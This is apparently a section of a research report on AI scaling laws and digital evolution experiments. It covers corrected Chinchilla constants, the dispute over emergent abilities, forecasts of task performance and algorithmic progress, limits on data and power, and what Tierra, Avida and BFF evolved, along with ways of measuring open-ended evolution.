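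The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, N is 7 × 10^10 and D is 1.4 × 10^12:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With a hundred times the compute, a developer could increase both parameters and training tokens tenfold, to 700 billion and 14 trillion. The two penalties would fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss to 1.81.

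These constants were slightly off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, an Epoch AI replication, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by measuring the position and colour of the dots in a published figure, then refitted the formula. They found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data penalty by about 13 per cent at typical dataset sizes. The original fitting software had also stopped before it found the best constants, which one of the original lead authors confirmed. The margins of error it reported were so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs.

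| Constants | Floor (E) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Chinchilla's loss | Loss at 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The corrected fit resolves a contradiction in the original work. When a compute budget is split optimally, moving a little compute from size to data makes no difference to the loss, so α times the size penalty must equal β times the data penalty. With the published constants, these products are 0.028 and 0.046 for Chinchilla, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more text, at about 70 tokens per parameter. But Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter, as their other two methods recommended. With the corrected constants, both products are about 0.028, which is consistent with that ratio.

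The correction also reduces the predicted drop in loss from a hundredfold increase in compute, from 0.12 to 0.09, because more of the remaining loss is part of the floor, E. That drop is about half of the loss above the floor with the published constants and about 56 per cent with the corrected ones. But E is a poor guide to any ceiling on ability, because it is extrapolated well past the measured losses and describes one particular collection of text.

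With the corrected constants, the hundredfold increase raises the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token from about 14 to about 15 per cent. Like OpenAI's law for GPT-3, the formula cannot predict which abilities the increase would bring.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3 could barely do short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP (13 billion parameters), and then improved sharply. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did substantially better.

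One of their cases shows that a model's failure at a task may not be a permanent limit. GPT-3 scored no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times the compute, scored above chance without the design change they had suggested.

If abilities appear without warning, researchers cannot use small models to forecast what larger ones will do. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps in ability come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the answer to a sum is five tokens long, and a model earns a mark only if every token is right. If the model has a probability p of getting each token right, and the tokens are independent, its chance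 of earning the mark is p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the expected score rises from 3 per cent to 17 to 59. Accuracy on each token improves smoothly, but on a small test the weakest model may score zero and appear to lack the ability.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. When answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. When answers had to be entirely correct but the test had many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

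Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring problem themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability smaller models gave to the right answer was already rising while their scores stayed flat. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because it does not account for the sudden improvement in the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. It also gives forecasters no way to predict when scores will start to rise.

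The scoring explanation does not cover every case either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam using two measures that give partial credit, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth). Performance still stayed flat until the training loss fell below a threshold, and then began to improve.

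More recent work suggests that chance in training can make progress look sudden. Two models with the same design and data can differ because each starts from random connection strengths, set by a number called the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks models of the same size split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails, and that the share that succeeds changes gradually with size. A developer who trains only one model at each size can therefore see a sudden breakthrough, when training fifty at each size would show the chance of success rising gradually.

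Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied individual training runs of language models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They trained models from ten random seeds at each size and saved copies throughout training. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once in the prompt. All the models with 160 million parameters or more learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. The timing varied between runs, though larger models learned the task earlier on average. In each model that learned it, the probability of the right answer stayed near zero and then jumped within a short stretch of training.

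The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. Baherwani and colleagues took the last copy saved before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the copy saved after it. This alone recovered most of the improvement, so the older copy already had nearly everything it needed except the right attention patterns. The models are tiny by current standards and the tasks are simple, but this is direct evidence that a network can acquire a skill abruptly while its overall loss declines smoothly.

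Strict scoring therefore explains many of the early examples of jumps in ability, but some jumps are real. For those, researchers can at best use small models to estimate the odds that a larger model will have the ability.

### Predicting task performance

Developers care more about how well the next model will do on specific tasks than about where an ability first appears. Attempts to predict this have had mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39 per cent), performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance was too noisy to use, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse as the models improved.

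Small choices in the set-up could also change the result. Loss depends on the text used to measure it, and measuring it on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets looked better for a question-answering task. On a test of common sense, one laboratory found irregular results, while another found a clean trend using different models and a different question format.

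Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more hopeful conclusion at Apple by leaving out the loss and predicting accuracy directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Here Q is the share of questions answered correctly, adjusted for guessing, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, with a rapid rise in the middle and slow gains near the top. If α were 0.3, for example, every tenfold increase in compute would halve −log Q, which is the same as replacing Q with its square root. A model that started at 6 per cent would go to 25, 50, 71 and then 84 per cent.

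They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the curve to the smaller runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute. Across twelve well-known tests, the average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on mathematical word problems. That is accurate enough to be useful, but they fitted the curve only to runs that beat chance by 5 points, so the method cannot be used to predict an ability before it appears. The largest run they predicted used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute of the largest run of 2025.

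*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to forecast a model's performance instead of using a fixed formula. The network receives the model's past scores during training and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked for model families it had not seen. However, it needs past scores on a task, so it can only extend a trend that has already started.

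These results are compatible. Accuracy is fairly predictable when the data and training recipe stay the same, current models already have some success at the task, and the next model is not much larger. Developers most want a forecast between generations, but they usually change the data and the recipe then.

### A single index of capability

Tests also stop distinguishing between models once the models answer nearly every question correctly, and a replacement test may be too hard for older models to score anything. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score per model, so researchers can follow progress over several years.

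The method resembles comparing pupils who sat different exams, which works as long as enough of them sat more than one. Each model has an unknown capability c, and each test has an unknown difficulty d and a steepness s, which describes how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model whose capability c equals a test's difficulty d should score 50 per cent. Epoch fits c, d and s to all the published results together. Only differences in c have meaning, so Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150.

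The best available score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. That yearly gain is three quarters of the gap between those two models. The speed-up is real progress on the tests Epoch includes, although the size of a point depends on that choice of tests and on the assumed formula.

The ECI tracks capability over time without holding any input constant. Budgets, chips, data, the number of researchers and methods have all changed since 2024, and the trend since then has been close to a straight line. If capability rises by a fixed amount whenever the inputs double, inputs that grow by a constant factor each year will produce a straight line even if the systems contribute nothing to their own growth.

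### More compute and better algorithms

To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, researchers estimate how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same loss. A method that needs half as much has the same effect as doubling the compute. Chinchilla's recipe of 20 tokens per parameter is an example. Under the corrected formula, Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give a loss of 2.00. A model that followed Chinchilla's recipe would reach that loss with about half the compute, entirely because it divides compute differently between parameters and tokens.

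*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the overall rate at which algorithms have improved. Based on more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023, it estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This had the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8 each year. Epoch estimated that actual training compute grew by a factor of four to five a year, so the combined effect was equivalent to multiplying compute by 11 to 14 each year. On a logarithmic scale, about 60 per cent of that growth came from more compute and 40 per cent from better algorithms.

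This division assumes that an improvement saves the same percentage of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this assumption fails for the most important improvement. The earlier estimate implied that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models and found that these innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10. They estimated from the literature that other innovations added less than another factor of 10.

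Gundlach and colleagues explained much of the gap by training transformers and LSTMs, the older networks they replaced, at a series of sizes. The transformers' loss fell more steeply as compute increased. If a new design's scaling exponent were 20 per cent larger than the old one's, for example, the factor by which it saves compute would grow as C^0.2, where C is the amount of compute. A million times more compute would then make its advantage 16 times larger. With gains of this kind included, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a factor of 6,930 at the scale of the largest models. Most of that came from the move to transformers, and small models had gained far less.

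Hestness and colleagues had seen no such change of slope between the designs they compared. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that today's language models share fixed exponents, so near-term improvements will lower the curve without changing its slope. These views can be reconciled if changes of slope are rare and come with a new kind of network. But the better option for a smaller design choice can also depend on scale. Lourie and colleagues tested two positions for the layers that keep the numbers inside a transformer in a steady range, and the one most developers now use became the better one as the models grew.

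If many improvements work this way, the line between compute and algorithms is partly artificial, because some algorithms became worth using only as compute grew. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would also be limited in what it could achieve, since some improvements help only in larger models and small trials cannot show their full value. Experiments also now cost developers more than the final training run, as Lourie and colleagues note.

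### Limits on data and power

Under the Chinchilla recipe, training data grows with the square root of compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND becomes C = 0.3D². The largest run of 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would need 41 trillion tokens by this rule. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will We Run Out of Data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. A run that used the whole stock once would take about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, 54 times the 2025 run. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach that level in two and a half years.

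Developers can get more out of the stock of text by training on it more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, and that further passes helped less and less. Four passes would raise the limit sixteenfold, which adds less than two years at the same rate of growth. But companies often train a small model on far more text than the recipe recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run, and this uses up the stock sooner.

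Liu and Gore think the worry about data is largely misplaced. They argue that the number of training steps limits the loss, so once a dataset is large and varied enough, developers could keep improving a model by training it for more steps on the same text. The theory in their position paper fits published results well, but most large runs use new text at each step, which makes it impossible to tell from those runs whether the steps or the text produced the gain. The finding that repeated text loses its value after several passes counts against the simplest form of their idea. Model-generated text and practice in simulated environments are other possible sources of data, but they have their own problems.

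Electricity is the tighter limit for a single site. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. The largest AI data centres of 2026 draw about a gigawatt, enough for some 700,000 of these chips. Running at 40 per cent of full speed for 100 days, they would perform about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times the largest run of 2025. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, but training on the whole stock of text would still require several such sites or a much longer run.

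In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. They judged that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by then if companies spread training over several sites, bought more efficient chips and spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a run would use 400 times as much compute as the largest run of 2025. If developers could find enough data to follow the Chinchilla recipe, the corrected formula predicts that this increase would reduce the part of the loss above the floor by about two thirds.

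In all of these experiments, people supplied the chips and the text, and the curves measure how performance improves as those inputs grow. The formula has no term for a model's effect on the supply of compute or data, or on the constants that better algorithms would change. Describing a system that drove its own growth would also require knowing how its capability affects its inputs, which no scaling experiment measures.

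## Digital evolution experiments: what self-copying programs have evolved

Scaling experiments train a network to meet a goal that people set, whereas in digital evolution experiments the programs that leave the most copies take over the computer's memory. Unlike von Neumann's automaton, these programs compete, so researchers can observe what copying, variation and selection produce together.

### Tierra: competition for memory

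The ecologist Thomas Ray wanted to skip the origin of life and recreate the much later burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor, and placed it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions.

Ordinary machine code evolves poorly because almost any random change breaks a program. Ray therefore simulated a computer, Tierra, with only 32 instructions. Its programs find places in memory by pattern instead of by numerical address, so a jump followed by 0001 goes to the nearest complementary pattern, 1110. A program can read and run its neighbours' code, but it can write only to its own memory and to that of the offspring it is building. When memory is about 80 per cent full, the system starts deleting programs, generally the oldest and those that have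 made the most errors. Copying flips roughly one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One came from a single flipped bit. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. The flip turned the first pattern into the second, so the program measured its length as 45 instructions and left the copying routine out of its offspring. Such an offspring cannot reproduce alone, but beside an ancestor it runs the ancestor's copying routine, and it reproduces faster because it has less to copy.

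Some 79-instruction programs then evolved resistance to this parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite overcame the resistance. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code overwrote the location and size stored in the parasite's processor, which from then on made copies of the hyper-parasite. After the hyper-parasites wiped out the parasites, 61-instruction programs appeared that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours. Finally, 27-instruction "cheaters" settled between those neighbours and took control of their processors. Ray had written only the ancestor, so the search was clearly autonomous.

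The parasites also kept the population varied. Ray switched mutation off and started a run with self-copying programs of 20 different sizes. After 30 million instructions, eight sizes were left. When he added one parasite and ran the same community for 35 million instructions, 16 sizes were left, including the parasite.

In runs that favoured small programs, the shortest self-copier had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*. This is close to self-modification, because evolution had improved the copying it depends on. But there is a limit to how short a program can become, and faster copying does not make the next mutation more likely to be useful.

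Tierra produced less novelty over long periods. Ray's longest run lasted 2.86 billion instructions. Under rules that favoured neither large nor small programs, populations stayed near the ancestor's size for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then moved to sizes of 400 to 800 within one or two million instructions. The dominant sizes kept changing inside that range, but Ray saw no population establish itself beyond it. Two populations that drifted towards longer programs died out, probably because programs of that length accumulated too many errors to copy themselves accurately. One run that favoured large programs produced some with more than 23,000 instructions, but their length does not show that they were more capable. Russell Standish later measured the complexity of Tierra's programs and found no growth.

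Every new ability that evolved in Tierra was a way of copying or of exploiting another program's copying. Tierra's world contains only memory, processor time and other programs, so the programs had little else to get better at.

### Avida: rewards for solving problems

Avida adds problems for the programs to solve. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how evolution produces an ability that depends on many parts. Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions that could only copy themselves. The programs could read 32-bit strings, and they gained processor time if they output the correct result of certain logic operations.

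EQU was the hardest of these operations. It compares two strings and gives a 1 wherever they agree, so for 0011 and 0101 the answer is 1001. Avida has a single logic instruction, NAND, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus the instructions that move data between them. The shortest EQU program Lenski and colleagues could write had 19 instructions.

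The researchers also rewarded eight simpler operations. An operation that needed n NANDs multiplied a program's processor time by 2^n, so NOT doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. The rewards were multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine operations received 2^25 (about 34 million) times the basic amount.

With all nine rewards in place, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, none of 50 did, even though those populations tried about 21 million different programs on average, compared with 12 million in the populations that had every reward.

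The simpler rewards matter because they let a population accumulate changes one at a time. Suppose an ability requires two changes, each of which occurs in one birth in a million. If the first change is rewarded, its carriers spread through the population, and the second arrives after roughly another million births, or two million in total. If the first change is not rewarded and soon disappears, both must occur in the same birth, which takes about a trillion births. An Avida run had around 57 million births, enough for the first route and far too few for the second.

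In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for it, and also used 22 of those 35 for simpler operations. The program differed from its parent by only one mutation, but its ancestors had accumulated the necessary parts over 110 steps. The step just before EQU was harmful because it destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, so a programmer who kept only improvements would have discarded it. When Lenski and colleagues reversed that step, the program could no longer perform EQU.

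The 23 populations also reached EQU in different ways, using between 17 and 43 essential instructions. No single simpler operation was necessary, and evolution could evidently do without the rewards for one or two of them as long as others were still rewarded. Lenski and colleagues ran 36 versions of the experiment with ten populations each, removing one or two of these rewards in each version. EQU evolved at least once in every version and in 124 of the 360 populations.

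Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had set up the experiment to favor their result, and answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a good answer for biology, where the question was whether small steps can produce a complex organ. It is less reassuring for anyone hoping to evolve intelligence without designing it, because the experimenters chose the nine operations, ranked them by difficulty and set the rewards. The lineage they studied closely could perform all nine by step 306, after which no rewarded problems remained. Extending the method to general reasoning would require a much longer series of rewarded problems, and nobody knows which ones would lead there.

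### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a program that a person wrote. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues asked whether self-copying could arise without one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random 64-byte programs in BFF, a language with ten instructions. All other byte values do nothing when run but can serve as data. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as a single program, then separated the halves and returned them to the soup. A BFF program can overwrite itself and its partner. The experiment had no fitness function to score the programs.

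To detect a takeover by self-copiers, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues subtracted the soup's size after compression with a standard program from the entropy of its individual bytes, both measured in bits per byte. The entropy is high when many byte values are common. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits and do not compress, so the difference is about zero. A soup full of copies of one program with varied bytes might have an entropy of 5 bits and compress to almost nothing, a difference of nearly 5. The researchers counted a difference of at least 1 as a takeover.

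Self-copying programs came to dominate 40 per cent of 1,000 soups within 16,000 epochs. One of these programs was a palindrome, because its loop copied the bytes in reverse order and only a palindrome reads the same after being reversed.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran several controls to test whether luck explained the result. When they stopped the runs after 128 epochs, self-copiers had taken over only 3 of 1,000 soups, so they were rarely present at the start. Planting a working self-copier in each soup raised the figure to 22 per cent over the same period, so most self-copiers die before they spread. When the researchers removed random mutation and fixed the order of the pairings, self-copiers still took over about half the soups in the full 16,000 epochs. They concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

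A follow-up by the same Google team, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), undercuts that conclusion. The team built a detector for individual self-copiers. It runs a program beside random partners for five generations, in several separate lines, and checks how many of its 64 bytes persist. This let the team distinguish a self-copier's first appearance from its spread, which the compression measure could not do. They then compared the soup with procedures in which programs never interact.

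| Procedure | Average number of programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, byte frequencies copied from the soup | 1.7 million |
| New random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| Mutating one byte in 50, frequencies copied from the soup | 10 million |
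| Mutating one byte in 50, half of the bytes instructions | 2.1 million |

Random search with a suitable mix of bytes is therefore faster than the soup, which the earlier work had credited with finding self-copiers. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to search. With the soup's own byte frequencies and small mutations, however, random change took twice as long as the soup. The better mixes do contain some human knowledge, since somebody decided that half of the bytes should be instructions, but that knowledge is slight.

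The BFF researchers also cancelled any interaction that joined already combined fragments into more complex ones. Self-copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over. The EQU function in Avida had to be built from parts that had evolved earlier, whereas the first self-copier in BFF is simple enough to appear by chance.

How simple a self-copying program can be depends on the language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself into the neighbouring program, and self-copiers took over almost every soup of programs within 1,000 epochs. SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, produced no self-copiers in billions of executions. The shortest one they could write in SUBLEQ had 60 bytes, and the shortest in a modified version had 25. The chance that 25 random bytes match a particular sequence is about one in 10^60. So even without a fitness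 function, the designers' choice of language strongly influences the outcome.

Evolution continued after the first takeover and, as in Tierra, the improvement was in how programs copied themselves. On a simulated Z80, a processor from the 1970s, the early self-copiers wrote to their neighbours through the stack, a temporary store for data. Programs that used the processor's block-copy instructions later replaced them.

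### Measuring open-endedness

*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) proposed a statistical test for whether an evolving system is still producing anything new, a question on which observers easily disagree. The test applies to both computer models and the fossil record, and is based on the idea that useful innovations persist.

The user first chooses what to count as a component, such as a genotype (one exact version of a program's code) or a family of species. Each component has a counter that rises by one for every time step in which the component exists. Three statistics follow:

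- Diversity, D, is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is the sum of all their counters divided by D.
- New activity is the sum of the counters that have only recently become high enough to suggest a real adaptation, also divided by D.

Suppose a population has three genotypes, aged 10, 40 and 250 steps. D is 3 and mean activity is 300/3 = 100. If few useless genotypes last beyond 30 steps, the user might count genotypes aged 30 to 50 steps as new adaptations. Only the second genotype falls in that range, so new activity is 40/3, or about 13.

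Useless components can also last a long time by luck. To measure this, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" alongside the real run. The shadow has the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths, but it picks at random which individuals reproduce and die. Activity in the real run is evidence of adaptation only if it exceeds the activity in the shadow.

They applied the test to Echo, computer scientist John Holland's model in which simple agents fight, trade and mate, and to two databases of fossils from about the past 570 million years. One database covers 7,111 families of all kinds of organism, and the other covers 3,358 families of marine animals.

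| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where Bedau and colleagues found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Neutral shadows; Echo with extreme mutation rates |
| 2. Bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3. Unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

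They suspected that no existing artificial system belonged in class 3, and said that creating one was among the field's highest priorities. *Diversity Evolution* later reported that every artificial system examined by then had either produced no adaptations or been bounded.

The comparison with fossils is less solid than the table suggests. The fossil record has no neutral shadow, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils was well adapted. Recent rocks also hold more fossils than old ones, which makes diversity appear to grow. Their definition of "unbounded" is also demanding, because it requires that the highest diversity so far, divided by the time elapsed, not shrink towards zero. Diversity that grew forever with the square root of time would fail, because the ratio would be 1/100 after 10,000 steps and 1/1,000 after a million. A finite record can't show what happens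 in the limit, so anyone applying the test has to judge the trend.

Alastair Channon claimed that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to pass a test for unbounded evolution. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes Geb's world as a 20-by-20 grid with at most one agent per square. A small neural network controls each agent and receives signals from the networks of nearby agents. The agents can turn, move, kill an agent in front of them or reproduce with it. Nothing scores them, so an agent's success depends entirely on what the others do, which changes as they evolve. Every agent begins with a one-bit genotype, and the genotypes can grow.

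Geb passed the original test. Channon then looked for faults in the test, especially in its use of the shadow, and revised that part. Geb passed the revised version too. He also cites Stout and Spector, who tried to make plainly unlifelike systems pass and failed, which gives the test some support. But Geb's networks can have no more than 20 neurons, so passing can't mean that its agents are on the way to human-level thought.

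Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* gives a stronger reason for doubt. He built a series of toy models, the last of which showed unbounded activity, but he called their success "underwhelming" and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the test measures.

Part of the problem is that the counters measure how long something lasts, not what it does. Channon counts a system as unbounded if either diversity or mean activity grows without limit. A single gene that never disappears adds one to its counter at every step, so it can raise the mean forever while diversity stays fixed. If new adaptations also kept appearing and replacing one another, such a system could pass the test without becoming more complex. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends the test as the best available, though little used, but similarly objects that the statistics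 do not show whether new activity builds on earlier innovations, the kind of accumulation that made EQU possible in Avida.

Researchers have since developed other measures, including the MODES toolbox and methods based on compression, which track diversity, complexity and the capacity to evolve further. These have not ended the disagreement, partly because "open-ended" has several meanings. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) distinguishes different kinds of open-ended evolution, including improvement in the ability to evolve, and a system can show some kinds without others. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) finds no full consensus on a definition. There is less dispute about the results so far. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), citing the AI researcher Kenneth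 Stanley, reports that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity.

### Small budgets and how to test whether they matter

These experiments show autonomous search, because the evolving programs reached working designs that nobody had written. None of the experiments has produced general problem-solving ability. Tierra and BFF produced programs that were better at copying themselves, and the best programs in Avida could perform nine logic operations.

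One reply is that the experiments were far too small to evolve anything else, and they did use very little computation. Ray's larger computers executed about a million Tierra instructions a minute, so his longest run would have taken two days. An Avida population executed about 30 instructions per program in each of 100,000 time steps.

| Run | Instructions executed |
|---|---|
| Tierra, longest run in 1991 | 3 × 10^9 |
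| Avida, one population | 10^10 |
| BFF, one soup over 16,000 epochs | at most 9 × 10^12 |

The largest AI training run of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Cotra estimates that all the nervous systems in animal evolution used 10^41. Digital evolution experiments fall short of both figures by 14 orders of magnitude or more. A real computer may need many operations to carry out one simulated instruction, but counting them would barely narrow the gap. If researchers had judged neural networks by training runs as small as these experiments, they would have missed nearly everything that networks can now do.

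On newer hardware, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reached about 3 billion instructions a second in one of their Forth experiments, using eight parallel threads. At that speed, Ray's longest run would take one second and an Avida population about four. The 1,000 BFF soups together may have executed almost 10^16 instructions, around a million times as many as one Avida population. The programs that took over were still copiers. However, nothing in BFF rewards solving a problem, so we can learn little from those runs about what a long series of rewards for progressively harder problems could achieve with the same amount of computation.

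Some systems levelled off before their computing budgets ran out. More computation helps only if a system is still improving, however slowly, or if a larger population would raise the level at which it stops. In Avida, the populations rewarded only for the logic function EQU tried nearly twice as many programs as the others but never evolved it, because the environment gave them no way to keep partial progress. It is unknown whether a billion times more computation would have been enough.

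Researchers could test whether the rules or the amount of computation limits these systems by borrowing the method of the scaling experiments. They would fix the language, the mutation rates and the rule that generates rewarded problems, choosing a rule that can produce harder problems indefinitely. They would then run the system for 10^10, 10^12 and 10^14 instructions, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict the result of a run of 10^18. The eight-thread machine would finish 10^14 instructions in about nine hours, and ten thousand such machines would finish 10^18 in the same time. Varying population size and run length separately would show which matters. If performance plateaus at the same height while the budget grows ten-thousandfold, the obstacle is the rules rather than computation. If performance keeps rising along the predicted curve, the reply that earlier budgets were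 too small is right over that range, and the curve would show how much computation further gains would need.

The score should come from problems the evolving programs have never encountered, because a population can become very good at the tasks it is rewarded for without improving at new ones. Researchers could take programs from the end of each run, place them and the original ancestor in separate worlds with unfamiliar problems, and let both evolve solutions for the same number of executed instructions. If the evolved programs adapt faster than the ancestor, and programs from larger runs adapt faster still, then evolution has improved their ability to improve. That would be evidence of self-modification as well as search.

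## Theories of why improvement continues or stops

Digital evolution experiments mostly levelled off, whereas neural networks kept improving as people gave them more data and compute. The evolution experiments used much less compute, which may explain part of the difference. It is also possible that extra complexity stops helping an evolving population but continues to help a network. Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn (2018), in *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks*, compared the two kinds of system directly and looked in both for three barriers that stop a process from producing anything new.

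### Barriers common to evolution and neural networks

One barrier to continued improvement is the loss of diversity. In an evolving population, the fastest-reproducing type takes over, and variants that might have led to something different disappear. Something similar happens in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. The first network often produces only a few kinds of image at a time and jumps between them, a problem called mode collapse.

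Another barrier is that complexity saturates, meaning that a more complicated design no longer has an advantage. Guttenberg and colleagues judged that artificial life researchers had overcome both barriers in some systems, though doing so restricted how they could build those systems.

The remaining barrier is that artificial systems do not form new kinds of individual. On Earth, single cells combined into animals, and selection began to act on the whole animal. A network that learns to play StarCraft may discover new strategies, but it cannot take up an unrelated activity on its own. Training makes millions of connections work towards one goal, a little like cells forming a body, but people usually choose the goal and the network's design in advance.

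### When complexity stops growing

One rule for complexity compares the pressure that increases it with the pressure that reduces it. Suppose the upward pressure at complexity c is 10/c, because each addition helps less than the last, and the downward pressure is always 0.1. Growth then stops at c = 100, and doubling the upward pressure to 20/c only raises that limit to 200. If the upward pressure shrinks towards zero as complexity grows, any constant downward pressure, however weak, will eventually stop growth.

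Growth in complexity also stops if the pressure towards it holds steady while its disadvantages increase. One disadvantage is that longer programs are more likely to contain copying errors. With one error per 1,000 instructions, a program of 80 instructions copies itself perfectly 92 per cent of the time, but a program of 5,000 does so less than 1 per cent of the time. For programs to keep getting longer, the error rate must therefore keep falling. Better copying machinery would lower it, but the instructions for that machinery also make the program longer.

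Competition can keep the upward pressure from fading. A tree gets more light by outgrowing its neighbours, however tall they already are. Real trees still stop growing taller, partly because lifting water gets harder with height. Guttenberg and the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld had earlier used this principle in a simulation of predators and prey, where an attacker needed a pattern that its victim's defences did not cover. Complexity rose a long way, then levelled off at a height that depended on the mutation rate and the size of the system.

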